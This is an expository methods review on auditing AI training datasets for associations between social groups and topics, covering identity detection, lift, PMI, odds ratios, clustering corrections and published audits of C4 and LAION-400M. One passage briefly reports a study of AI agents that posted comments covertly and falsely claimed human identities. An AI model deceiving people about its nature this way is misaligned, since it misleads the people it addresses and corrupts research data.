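Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched C4 with a classifier that other researchers had trained on Twitter posts. It flagged 280,604 documents, or 0.07% of the collection. Three native speakers with training in linguistics then judged a sample of the flagged texts. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Raising the cut-off, the usual remedy for false matches, would have increased the share of false matches in this sample.

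Many of the false matches were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. In the filtered version of C4, the annotators thought 51% of the texts that did have features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things. About 12% of the flagged documents in that version overlapped substantially with hip-hop lyrics.

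A table of topics by dialect would therefore probably put music near the top for Black writers, for reasons that have little to do with what most Black people write about. On other topics, spurious matches would hide most of the difference between groups. With 77% of matches spurious, a true rate of 15% among Black writers, against 5% among others, would be measured as about 7%.

### Self-description

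People's descriptions of themselves, where they exist, are better evidence of identity than a guess. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl and paired each with another page from the same site, which links a sample of text to a description of whoever produced it.

Lucy and colleagues grouped the "about" pages into 50 topics by vocabulary, without a fixed taxonomy. They used another classifier to separate individuals from organisations, and organisations made up about three quarters of the sites. For individuals, they extracted social roles, such as those in "I am a designer, entrepreneur, and mother". A word search would also have picked up other people mentioned on the page, such as customers, so they labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a language model to find only the words writers applied to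 themselves. The model had an F1 score of 0.90 and found at least one role on 78% of individuals' pages. For location, they used entity linking to identify places and assigned each site to the country its page mentioned most.

AboutMe leaves out race and gender, partly because people seldom state them on such pages and partly because of the risk of getting them wrong. People may omit these details even when asked for them directly. On r/AskDocs, which requests them, over 90% of posts gave a gender and an age but only 19% gave a race. People who mention an identity may also write about different things from people who don't.

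Some self-descriptions are false. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses comments that AI agents posted covertly in a field experiment, and one of its coding categories covers identities the agents claimed in the first person. Software that searches for phrases such as "as a nurse" or "as a Black man" would not distinguish an AI agent's claim from a person's.

Honest descriptions don't fit neatly into categories either. Wang and colleagues used a language model to find recurring themes in their participants' answers, such as speaking several languages or not quite belonging to one's own racial group. For the typical theme, race explained only 15% of the variation in who mentioned it, gender 12% and sexual orientation 22%. Two people who choose the same category may write about different things, so a group's average topics may describe few of its members well.

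Participants also reported that others judged their race and gender mostly by appearance, and their orientation by their relationships. This perceived identity is a separate thing to measure, and auditors estimate it when they run image classifiers on LAION-400M.

### Overlapping groups and changing words

A page that contains both "Black" and "women" may discuss Black men in one paragraph and white women in the next. Searching for the phrase "Black women" avoids this, but finds only text whose writer chose to mention both race and gender. Combining a race match with a gender match also compounds their errors. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right only 64% of the time. In practice the errors are often related, as with the name tools, which are much less accurate for Chinese women than for either Chinese men or women in general.

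Small groups often have too little text to subdivide. Gupta had 177,850 posts, but the shares he reports imply that only about 90 were by people who identified themselves as American Indian and 13 by people who identified themselves as Hawaiian. Dividing those by gender and topic would leave almost no posts in each category. His method also simplified mixed identities by classifying "Latino white female" as Latino.

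The words used for identity groups also change over time. Díaz and colleagues note that a list of disability terms written 30 years ago would differ from one written today. A list of current terms will favour recent text and organisations that follow current usage, while a list of older terms will favour older documents, so the choice of list can shift which topics appear in the results. Slang changes faster. In *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, annotators check whether each sentence uses a term in its slang meaning, and they can mark the answer as unclear. Some words are an insult from one writer and a plain self-description from another, and TIDAL marks 124 entries as both neutral and pejorative.

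### Whether to guess at all

Guessing someone's gender or race can wrong that person even if no one acts on the guess. Lockhart and colleagues argue that such guesses override people's own account of themselves, and that some groups bear more of the burden because they are misclassified more often. Three of the researchers who wrote *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of linking names to demographic traits, are trans and say their names are probably unintelligible to tools that infer these traits.

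Lockhart and colleagues' first recommendation is that researchers consider not inferring gender or race from names. Researchers rarely try to infer disability or sexuality this way, however useful the information would be, and Lockhart and colleagues think gender and race seldom deserve different treatment. They accept the method for studying how others perceive people, such as whether journal editors treat authors with East Asian names differently. By the same reasoning, an auditor could use names to study how a collection depicts people whom readers would assume are Black, but not to report how many Black people it contains or what they write about.

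If auditors do go ahead, Lockhart and colleagues advise them to publish only totals for a population and to check those totals against a survey of the same population. Such a survey is feasible for authors with e-mail addresses, but the people who appear in a web crawl usually can't be contacted.

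## How is a disproportionate association calculated?

The calculation starts from four counts. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 documents. Of these, 20,000 mention group A, 50,000 carry the label "health", and 3,000 do both. Assume for now that every label and every match is correct.

| | Health | Not health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention group A | 3,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| Don't mention group A | 47,000 | 933,000 | 980,000 |
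| All documents | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |

Health accounts for 15% of the documents about group A and 5% of all documents. *Lift* is the first share divided by the second, so here it is 3. If the group and the topic were unrelated, about 1,000 documents would cover both, but the collection has about 3,000.

Lift is the same when calculated in the other direction. Group A appears in 2% of all documents and 6% of health documents, which again gives a lift of 3. In this collection, 85% of the documents about A are on other subjects and 94% of the health documents never mention A, so a lift of 3 doesn't mean that most text about A is medical or that most medical text is about A.

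*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) is the logarithm of the lift. In base 2, the result is 1.58 bits. Zero means no association, and a doubling and a halving are equally far from zero, at +1 and −1. Some researchers use natural logarithms, which would give 1.10 for the same data, so a PMI is ambiguous unless its base is stated.

The *odds ratio* compares A with everyone else. The odds that a document about A is on health are 3,000 to 17,000, and the odds for the other documents are 47,000 to 933,000. Dividing the first by the second gives about 3.5. This is higher than the lift partly because A's own documents are left out of the comparison group, and partly because odds rise faster than shares.

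Some audits report *relative change*, which is lift minus 1, so the figure for A would be +200%. Girrbach and colleagues used this measure for images in LAION-400M whose captions contain crime-related words. Men's share of those images was 57% above their usual share, and the share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% above theirs. Relative change can exaggerate the difference between two such associations, because larger groups have a lower maximum lift. A group that makes up half the baseline can at most double its share. If men started at 50%, a rise of 57% would take them to 78.5%, for an odds ratio of about 3.7. A group that rose by 206% from 2% would have an odds ratio of about 3.2. Auditors who compare large groups with small ones should therefore also report odds ratios.

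### Choosing the baseline

Most documents in a web crawl are not about people. Suppose that only 400,000 of the million documents mention a person, that these include all the documents about A, and that 40,000 of the 400,000 are on health. With these documents as the baseline, the health share is 10%, and A's lift falls from 3 to 1.5. The text about A is the same, but the baseline no longer includes product pages, software manuals and other text that doesn't mention people.

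The choice of baseline depends on what the auditor considers normal. An auditor who uses the whole collection compares pages about A with all pages, including those about camera lenses, and calls A disproportionately associated with health if pages about A are more often medical. An auditor who uses only documents about people assumes that writers should connect A with health about as often as they connect people in general with it. This is usually closer to what an auditor of stereotypes means, but it requires a reliable way to find documents about people. The baseline in the crime-word analysis was narrower still, because Girrbach and colleagues left out images in which the identities were mixed or unclear. About 45% of the images with people had no clear race or ethnicity.

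Comparing two groups directly avoids part of the problem. In *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) showed that subtracting one group's PMI from another's cancels out the topic's overall rate, leaving the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' shares. If 12% of documents about group B are on health, A's share is 1.25 times B's, whichever of the two baselines the auditor started from. In the paper's example from English Wikipedia, "nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near words such as "she" and "woman" as near words such as "he" and "man". The result still depends on the choice of group B. Comparing elderly people with children, for example, would give a different answer from comparing them with adults of working age.

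In the SoUnD framework, Díaz and colleagues don't specify a baseline or how large an association must be before an auditor flags it, so the auditor has to choose both.

### What a list of top topics leaves out

Besides lacking a baseline, the usual list of top topics gives no effect size, so a reader can't tell a lift of 1.1 from a lift of 11, or see how many documents support each entry. The order also depends heavily on the measure, as a few more invented topics for group A show:

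| Topic | Documents in collection | Documents about A | Share of A's documents | Lift | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 200,000 | 4,400 | 22% | 1.1 | 7.0 |
| Health | 50,000 | 3,000 | 15% | 3.0 | 60.3 |
| Business | 150,000 | 2,400 | 12% | 0.8 | −11.7 |
| Hearing aids | 400 | 160 | 0.8% | 20 | 33.7 |
| Falconry | 25 | 2 | 0.01% | 4.0 | 1.9 |

By frequency the top three are news, health and business. But news is common everywhere, and business is actually less common for A than for the collection as a whole. By lift or PMI the top three are hearing aids, falconry and health. Falconry gets there on the strength of two documents. (The last column is explained below.)

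A rare label can reach a very large ratio if it happens to occur only once with one of the two groups. *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021) ranked the labels in a large image collection by how much more they were associated with "woman" than with "man". The top 100 labels by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is based on a ratio, each occurred on between 15 and 10,551 images and included "Treggings" and "Boho-chic". The paper also ranked labels by the share of "woman" images with the label minus the share of "man" images with it. The top 100 by that measure each occurred on between 6,104 and 785,045 images and included "Happiness" and "Fashion".

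Aka and colleagues recommend a normalised PMI, which divides the PMI by a measure of how rare the pair is. For the invented table, this gives 0.34 for hearing aids, 0.19 for health and 0.11 for falconry, which is a more sensible order. Their top 100 labels by normalised PMI included both common and rare ones. Unlike lift, the normalised score has no simple interpretation.

Even a reliable high PMI can also mislead readers about what is typical. Girrbach and colleagues used PMI to find the topics most associated with each combination of gender and race. For both men and women perceived as Southeast Asian, the results included sepak takraw, a sport in which players kick a ball over a net. The sport is distinctive of that group, but the ranking doesn't show whether it accounts for a tenth of the descriptions or a thousandth.

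### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) encountered both problems in *Fightin' Words* when they looked for the words that separated Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. Ranking words by difference in shares put "to" and "the" near the top. With odds ratios, "April" scored as more Republican than "baby", by 7.4 to 5.4.

The usual remedy is to drop items below a minimum count. Monroe and colleagues object that items just above the minimum then fill the top of the list. Their example is a popular ranking of American baby names by the mother's education, which included only names that occurred at least ten times. They suspected that most of the top names had occurred ten times or barely more.

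Their own method adds imaginary documents to each group before calculating anything. These documents form the *prior*, and they have the same mix of topics as the collection as a whole, so they pull every group towards the average. For one group and one topic, let y be the number of documents on the topic and n the group's total. Let a₀ be the number of imaginary documents and a the number of those that are on the topic. The log-odds are then

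ln[(y + a) ÷ (n + a₀ − y − a)].

The auditor calculates the log odds of the topic for group A and for all other documents, then subtracts the second result from the first. Adding 1,000 imaginary documents to each side, 50 of them on health, lowers the odds ratio for A and health from 3.50 to 3.37. A much smaller group, with 30 of its 200 documents on health, also has a health share of 15%, but its odds ratio drops from 3.35 to 1.36 because the imaginary documents outnumber the real ones by five to one.

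The last step is to divide the difference in log-odds by its standard error, which is roughly

√[1 ÷ (y + a) for group A + 1 ÷ (y + a) for the others].

The result is a z-score. The last column of the table shows z-scores calculated with the full formula, which has two further terms that matter for common topics. Health now ranks first and hearing aids second, while falconry falls below 1.96, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

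The prior also handles zero counts. If no document about A were on falconry, the PMI would be minus infinity, but the log-odds with a prior would still be finite.

A z-score measures strength of evidence, which grows with the number of documents. News has a z-score of 7 with a lift of only 1.1, because a million documents are enough to detect almost any difference. The z-score is therefore useful for ordering a list but describes poorly how skewed the text is. The auditor also chooses the size of the prior, which matters most for the smallest groups.

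### How uncertain is the result?

Counting every document in C4 gives the exact lift for that collection, apart from labelling errors. A margin of error makes sense only if the collection is treated as a sample of something larger, such as what another month's crawl would have contained. Koplenig (2019) questions the assumptions needed to generalise in this way in *Against statistical significance testing in corpus linguistics*. An auditor who accepts this objection can still use an interval to see whether a result depends on only a few documents.

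Valentini and colleagues give a simple formula. The standard error of the natural logarithm of the odds ratio is the square root of the sum of 1 divided by each of the four counts. For A and health, that is

√(1/3,000 + 1/17,000 + 1/47,000 + 1/933,000) ≈ 0.020.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the log scale, then converting back, gives a 95% interval of 3.37 to 3.65 for the odds ratio. For falconry, the interval is 1.0 to 18.

 

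*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using standard intervals of this kind with fewer than a few hundred data points, which would rule them out for many rarely mentioned groups.

The formula also treats every document as independent evidence, but pages from one website share authors, subjects and templates. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) shows how misleading a false assumption of independence can be. In a collection of 409 works of British fiction, male authors use the name "Matilda" almost three times as often as female authors. A standard chi-squared test, which treats each word as independent, gives a probability below 0.0001 that chance alone would produce such a difference. But only five of the texts contain the name, and a single book by a man accounts for 408 of its 577 uses. A test that treats whole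 texts as the unit gives a probability of 0.78.

In a web crawl, documents are clustered by website instead of by book. The *design effect* estimates roughly how much clustering increases the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives it as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the average number of items per cluster and ρ is how alike the items within a cluster are, from 0 to 1. Suppose A's 20,000 documents come from 400 websites, 50 from each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 15.7, so the documents carry about as much information as 1,270 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 15.7, or about 4, and the interval for the odds ratio widens to 3.0 to 4.1.

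Adjustments this large occur in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on a reading test for language models tripled when he accounted for several questions sharing a passage. The correction becomes unreliable when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50.

Resampling makes fewer assumptions. The auditor draws websites at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original collection, recalculates the lift, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If one website supplies most of the association, the results will vary widely with how often that site is drawn. *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) describes a related method that works with almost any measure of association.

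Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that the most common source in C4 supplies less than 0.05% of it, but a single website could still skew the result for a rarely mentioned group. A site with 0.01% of C4's documents would have about 36,000 pages, while C4 has roughly 110,000 mentions of old age, so one large directory of care homes could shape the entire result for "elderly".

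Duplicates are an extreme case of the same problem. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in two other large collections, RedPajama and LAION-2B-en, were duplicates. They counted only exact copies, so they would have missed a page that a company reuses with a different town name. If 1,000 of the 3,000 documents on A and health were copies of one press release, keeping a single copy would reduce the lift from 3 to 2.1. Whether to remove the copies depends on whether the study is about the text used to train a model, which would include all 1,000 if the collection was not cleaned, or about what writers choose to discuss, since the copies reflect only one writer's choice.

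### Many comparisons at once

Twenty groups and 700 topics make 14,000 pairs. If no real associations existed, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still flag about 700 of them. These chance findings are another reason not to run every analysis the SoUnD framework allows.

Valentini and colleagues used the *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged results. The auditor sorts the pairs by p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large if there were no association), smallest first. With 14,000 pairs and a 5% limit, the auditor compares the first p-value with a threshold of 5% ÷ 14,000, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. The auditor then flags the last pair whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and every pair before it. Such corrections can change a conclusion. *evalci*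 (2026), which introduces software for comparing language models, re-analysed a public ranking and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

The correction works only if the auditor counts every pair examined, including those left out of the published table. It also can't fix p-values that are too small because they were calculated without accounting for which texts came from the same website.

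### Labels, long documents and cut-offs

If a classifier can give a document several labels, the shares for a group add up to more than 100%. Suppose documents about A get three labels on average and documents in general get 1.5. Most topics will then have a lift above 1 for A, because documents about A are longer or more varied. Counting labels instead of documents removes this effect. Health accounts for 3,000 of the 60,000 labels on A's documents (5%) and 50,000 of the 1,500,000 labels in the collection (3.3%). This gives a lift of 1.5, whereas counting documents gives 3. Classifiers that allow only one label per document have a different drawback, because a rise in one topic's share forces a fall in the others.

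Counting associations by document can link a social group to a topic that appears only in an unrelated part of a long document. The longest document that Elazar and colleagues found in RedPajama is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with 28 million tokens. It presumably mentions nearly every social group and nearly every sensitive topic, so a count by document would link them all. A newspaper's archive page causes the same problem on a smaller scale.

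The remedy is to look only at the text around each mention of the group. Valentini and colleagues counted words within a window of ten, but a topic classifier needs more text, so a paragraph is a more practical unit. However, a short passage can lose the context that makes the topic clear, and a long article will contribute many passages that are not independent. Image captions have a similar problem because a caption describes the whole picture. Girrbach and colleagues therefore used only images that showed one gender when they measured how social roles such as "sailor" were divided between men and women.

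The cut-off for the classifier's confidence score can affect the lift as much as any of the factors above. Suppose the counts so far used a cut-off of 0.5. At 0.8, perhaps only 900 of A's documents and 30,000 in the whole collection would still count as health. The shares would be 4.5% and 3%, and the lift would be 1.5. This result would suggest that many of A's health documents were borderline cases, where classifier error is most likely. Once the scores exist, repeating the calculation at several cut-offs takes very little computation. Girrbach and colleagues tried a stricter cut-off for their race labels and reported that it did not affect their findings.

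### Splitting the documents by source

A difference can shrink, vanish or reverse when the auditor looks at each kind of source separately. Take the 400,000 documents that mention people and divide them into those from medical websites and those from everywhere else:

| Source | Documents about A | On health | Documents about other people | On health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical sites | 4,000 | 2,600 (65%) | 20,000 | 14,000 (70%) |
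| All other sites | 16,000 | 400 (2.5%) | 360,000 | 23,000 (6.4%) |
| Together | 20,000 | 3,000 (15%) | 380,000 | 37,000 (9.7%) |

Overall, documents about A are more often on health than documents about other people. But they are less often on health when documents from medical sites and documents from all other sites are compared separately. This reversal, known as *Simpson's paradox*, occurs because 20% of A's documents come from medical sites, against about 5% of the others. If A's documents were spread across the two kinds of site in the same proportions as everyone else's, only 5.8% of them would be on health.

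The difference can also disappear within each kind of site. If A had the same health shares as other people on each kind, 70% and 6.4%, its overall share would be 19%, about twice that of other people.

Both ways of counting are valid. A model trained on the whole collection is exposed to the combined 15%, whatever its origin. The split shows where that figure comes from, and so what a developer could do about it. In this example, adding more non-medical text about A would reduce the association, but editing how individual sites write about A would have little effect. The split does not explain why so much of the available text about A comes from medical sites.

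Monroe and colleagues made a similar split when they compared how women and men in the Senate spoke about abortion. More of the women were Democrats, so to avoid mixing gender with party, they compared women and men among the Democrats only. One of the clearest differences was whether a speaker said "woman" or "mother". Each split leaves fewer documents per cell, and an auditor who tries enough splits will eventually find one that removes an unwelcome result, so it is best to choose the sources before looking at the topics. Matched comparisons extend splitting to several characteristics at once.

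### What a report should state

For others to check an association, an auditor needs to publish at least:

- the four counts behind each group and topic, from which a reader can calculate any of the measures above;
- the baseline, described in words, and the reason for choosing it;
- the identity terms, the classifier and its version, and the confidence cut-off, with results for at least one other cut-off;
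- whether the unit is a document, a passage or a label, and what happened to duplicates;
- the number of websites as well as the number of documents, and an interval that allows for clustering;
- how many pairs the auditor examined, including those not shown;
- the result within each main type of source.

Most of this information fits on one line per association. The line for the invented group A might read: "Health: 3,000 of 20,000 documents about A, from 400 websites, against 40,000 of 400,000 documents about people; lift 1.5; odds ratio against other people 1.6 (95% interval 1.4 to 1.9, adjusted for clustering); the association reverses when medical and other sites are analysed separately."

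## Which topics do audits find attached to which groups?

Published audits rarely include all the counts and checks a reader would need to recalculate an association. Some give only the names of the most frequent topics. Others measure a group's association with crime words or a negative tone rather than with a topic. The audits also cover different kinds of text, including web pages, image captions, stories written by language models and chatbot conversations, so similar-looking findings may not be about the same thing.

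### Gender and age in web pages

In the SoUnD demonstration on C4, Díaz and colleagues listed the topics that occurred most often with words for gender and age:

| Term | Most frequent topics |
|---|---|
| Woman | Books and literature, history, entertainment |
| Man | Books and literature, history, religion |
| Girl | Online media, journals, entertainment |
| Boy | Books and literature, history, religion |
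| Female | Books and literature, entertainment, online media |
| Male | Medical literature, books and literature, biological sciences |
| Ageing | Medical literature, skin care, face care, anti-ageing, nutrition |
| Old age | Medical literature, books and literature, health conditions, history, retirement |
| Elderly | Medical literature, retirement, assisted living, geriatrics, health conditions |

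"Woman" and "man" share two of their three listed topics. The third is entertainment for "woman" and religion for "man". The lists don't include rates, so religion could be a close fourth for "woman". Díaz and colleagues describe the topics for women and men as similar, but also write that women have relatively more associations with celebrity topics such as beauty and gossip. Neither beauty nor gossip appears in the published lists, so readers cannot check that claim.

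The choice of word seems to matter at least as much as the gender. "Man" is associated with history and religion, and "male" with medicine and biology. The clinical use of "male" probably explains its topics, and older religious texts use "man" for people in general, so neither set of topics is good evidence of how web pages portray men. Similarly, "ageing" is associated with skin care and anti-ageing products, whose buyers need not be old, while "elderly" is associated with assisted living and geriatrics. The words most associated with "ageing" include "wrinkles" and "collagen", and those for "elderly" include "dementia" and "frail".

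C4's pronoun counts show about 1.6 male pronouns for every female one. Díaz and colleagues first describe the counts of nouns such as "woman" and "boy" as similarly skewed, but later call them more balanced. They give no accuracy figures for the classifiers in these toy demonstrations and did not aim to produce new scientific results, so the lists are better used as leads for a closer audit than as findings about C4.

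### Sexual orientation and gender identity in image captions

The demonstration on LAION-400M used the same topic classifier on the captions. These are the top three topics for each term:

| Term | Most frequent topics |
|---|---|
| Gay | LGBT, LGBT porn, online images |
| Lesbian | Adult videos, LGBT porn, porn |
| Bisexual | LGBT, porn, online images |
| Queer | LGBT, events and listings, online images |
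| Transgender | LGBT, social issues, discrimination |
| Heterosexuality | Porn, adult videos, porn |

The top topic for four of the six terms is "LGBT", which only repeats that the caption names an LGBT group. Among the remaining topics, sexual ones are prominent for "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual". The captions for "transgender" are about social issues and discrimination, and those for "queer" include event listings. Pornographic sites use "lesbian" and "gay" as genre labels, so many of the captions for those two terms probably advertise videos and have little to do with the lives of lesbians and gay men.

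The paper's text and figure give different topics for "heterosexuality". In both versions of the text, Díaz and colleagues write that the most frequent topic is "LGBT Porn", and they suggest that the word is linked to a subgenre of pornographic videos. The figure in the 2024 version lists three pornographic topics, "Porn", "Adult Videos" and "Porn" again. A ranking should not contain the same topic twice, so one of the entries is probably a shortened label, perhaps for "LGBT Porn". If none of them stands for "LGBT Porn", the published results do not support the suggestion about a subgenre.

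Díaz and colleagues also ran an image classifier that detects sexual content on the pictures paired with these terms. They warn that filtering out the sexual material could remove nearly half the instances of some identity terms. Because one classifier uses captions and the other uses pictures, their agreement makes a gross labelling error less likely. However, they did not compare these results with captions that contain "woman" or "man". Earlier researchers had found sexually explicit depictions of women in LAION-400M, so some of the association may apply to women in general.

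### Crime words and perceived ethnicity

Girrbach and colleagues grouped the images in LAION-400M by how the people in them look, which let them include people whose captions mention no identity. They first used a detection model to draw boxes around 277 million apparent people, then discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

To label the boxes, the researchers had three vision-language models (which process both pictures and text) classify a sample. They then trained one classifier for gender and another for race or ethnicity, almost entirely on cases where all three models agreed. On held-out images, the gender classifier was right 97.2% of the time and the race classifier 87.4%. These images were easier than average because all three models had agreed on them too. On two outside datasets, the gender classifier scored 95% and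 90%.

Two people then labelled 648 images for comparison. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For race and ethnicity, it averaged 0.638 between a person and the classifier and 0.654 between the two people. The classifier therefore agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other, but disagreements were common in both cases. Disagreement was high over whether someone was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over whether someone was East Asian or Southeast Asian. For gender, neither the people nor the classifier confused men with women, although the classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where people answered "unclear".

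Next, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. They compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of all images, leaving out those with mixed or unclear identities.

| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
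| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The lift for crime words in captions is about 3.1 for people perceived as Middle Eastern, 1.5 for those perceived as Black and 0.8 for those perceived as White. A crime word in the caption counts for anyone in the picture, so the figures don't distinguish suspects from victims, police officers, lawyers or actors in crime films. Middle Eastern was also one of the categories that people and the classifier found hardest to separate from others.

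The tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The highest share was 40%, for people perceived as Middle Eastern. This is only partly independent evidence, because a caption about a murder or robbery is likely to count as negative and also contain a crime word. The pattern held when the researchers replaced their word-based sentiment tool with trained classifiers.

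### Topics for fourteen groups

For a broader view of subjects, Girrbach and colleagues combined the two genders with seven racial or ethnic categories. They did not use the original captions here, which often say little about the people shown. Instead, a vision-language model wrote a new description of each person. The researchers converted these descriptions into numbers and trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each text with a small number of recurring features, to find common themes. They matched the features to a list of topics, calculated the PMI of each topic with each group, and combined the results of 24 autoencoders. Finally, they condensed the top 20 topics for each group into five keywords by hand:

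| Perceived group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Basketball, football, assault/injury, championship, population growth | Sports/gymnastics, consumer confidence, poverty/hunger, skin/beauty, cultural policy |
| East Asian | Anime/comics, video games, martial arts, Chinese culture, energy/weapons | Anime/comics, Chinese culture, school/languages, Asian car brands, pets/dolls |
| Latino | Bull and horse riding, luxury cars, enduro, soccer/rugby, Mormonism | Enduro, Lamborghini, culture, nutrition, women's rights |
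| Middle Eastern | Islam, firearms/weapons, military, public service, drought/deserts | Islam, data protection, hardware modding, archaeology, culture |
| South Asian | Kabaddi, cricket, Indian religions, Bollywood, Islam | Indian religions, kabaddi, traditional music, Bollywood, Islam |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, sepak takraw, martial arts, meat/seafood, work/labour | Culture, sepak takraw, fruit/vegetables, markets, natural medicine |
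| White | Men's health, ice hockey, ageing, car racing, management | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, BMX freestyle, flowers, surfing |

Many of these topics are sports, religions and entertainment from the region associated with the group. Others match stereotypes, such as weapons for Middle Eastern men and poverty for Black women. A few, such as hardware modding (altering computer equipment) for Middle Eastern women, fit no obvious pattern and may be noise. General subjects such as health, ageing and pregnancy appear for White people, which Girrbach and colleagues take as a sign that the dataset treats White people as the default. Car racing, surfing and ice hockey also appear for White people, but fit that interpretation less well.

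The method may have produced some of the regional associations. To find training images for the race classifier, the researchers searched for captions with words linked to particular countries. A classifier trained this way could learn to use clothing, a sports kit or a desert background as evidence of ethnicity. If it labelled a man in a kabaddi match as South Asian partly because of the match, it would create the association that the audit reports. The descriptions are another possible source. The model that generated them comes from the same family as one of the three models behind the race labels, so the two may share biases in how they interpret images.

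### Named ethnicities and nationalities in web text

An audit that searches the text for keywords finds a different set of people. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched sentences from more than 3 million English documents in Common Crawl for 97 keywords covering ten kinds of identity, including race, nationality, religion and disability, but not age.

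Many matches for such keywords are not about people, as in "Asian cuisine" or "blind date". The IBM researchers wrote a short definition for each keyword, such as "a person of Asian race/ethnicity". For each keyword, they had Mixtral, a large language model, decide whether the word had that meaning in 1,000 sentences, and then trained a smaller model to make the same decision at scale. Agreement between the two models averaged 0.59 on Cohen's kappa. People also labelled sentences for a few keywords, and their agreement with each other and with the models ranged from 0.56 to 0.70, so the results probably still include some sentences about food and dating.

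Another small classifier labelled the *regard* of each sentence, meaning whether it presents people positively, negatively or neutrally. A sentence can have a grim subject and still show positive regard, such as one praising a nurse's work in a war. The classifier's F1 score was 0.91 overall and 0.82 on a macro average, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. These scores mostly measure agreement with Mixtral, because the researchers used Mixtral both to label the training sentences and to check the test set.

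Udagawa and colleagues measured associations with single words instead of topics. For each word, they divided its rate in sentences about one group by its average rate across comparable groups, which is a form of lift. For "Arab", this mostly produced names such as "Palestinian" and "Syrian". To find words with a more social meaning, they calculated a second ratio for each kind of regard, such as negative. This is the share of sentences containing both the word and the group that show that regard, divided by the average share of the three kinds. A word's score is the lower of the two ratios. The average share is always one third, so the second ratio cannot exceed 3. For example, a word that is five times as common as usual with a group, in sentences that are 60% negative, scores 1.8.

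Ranked this way, the negative words for "Arab" included "terrorist" and "bomb", and the positive ones included "generosity" and "hospitality". The negative words for "Mexican" included "drug", "illegal" and "deportation". For "Black", even the ranking by frequency alone included "unarmed", "brutality" and "custody", which suggests that many of the sentences are about police violence against Black people. This is a good reason not to assume that the crime words in LAION-400M describe offenders, although the captions there may be about other events.

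White people had the highest share of sentences with negative regard among the racial groups, at over 20%. The typical negative words were "supremacist", "racists" and "mob". Neutral words for "white" included "pounds", "inches" and "weighing", which evidently come from police descriptions of suspects and missing people. In LAION-400M, White people were underrepresented in images with crime words. The two results are compatible because a search for "white" finds many sentences about racism, while an image classifier also counts the many White people whose captions don't mention race.

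Passing events also affect the results. The words most associated with "Ukrainian" included "inquiry", "Trump", "phone" and "call", presumably because of the 2019 phone call that led to Donald Trump's first impeachment. A crawl from 2022 or later would probably give a very different list.

Udagawa and colleagues checked their words for 53 nationalities against SeeGULL, a published list of stereotypes. The top 500 words for each nationality included 47% of the list's offensive stereotypes, compared with 25% when they ranked words by frequency alone. They also removed sentences until at most 1% of the sentences about any group were negative. "Terrorist" then appeared with "Arab" at 46% of its previous rate, and "supremacist" with "white" at 19%. They did not train a language model on the altered text.

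### Queer characters in text by language models

When language models write the text, an auditor can use the same setting for every group. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) gave models roles in everyday situations: renting a home, seeing a doctor, chatting with a friend, discussing work and dealing with a recommendation letter. Each prompt gave one character an identity. Twenty identities were queer, such as "gay man" or "trans woman", nine were majority identities, such as "straight woman" or "cis man", and three were simply "man", "woman" and "person". Comparing the queer and majority identities separates the effect of a queer identity from the effect of mentioning sexuality or gender identity at all, which audits of existing text can rarely do.

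The revised version of the paper covers four open-weight models: Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5 (2026). Ghosal and colleagues collected 18,600 responses for each model in each setting. Software then grouped similar responses into topics, without using a preset list.

Comparisons between two identity groups used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. It averages the groups' topic distributions, measures how far each group's distribution is from that average, and averages the two distances. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the groups have no topics in common. Suppose 30% of the responses for queer characters and 10% of those for other characters are about pronouns, and the rest are about work. The divergence is only 0.047, even though pronouns are three times as common a topic for queer characters.

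The queer group differed significantly from both other groups for every model and setting, though with so many responses, even small differences can be statistically significant. The software found a separate set of topics for each combination of model and setting, so the scores cannot be compared across combinations, and the study does not show which model has the narrowest range.

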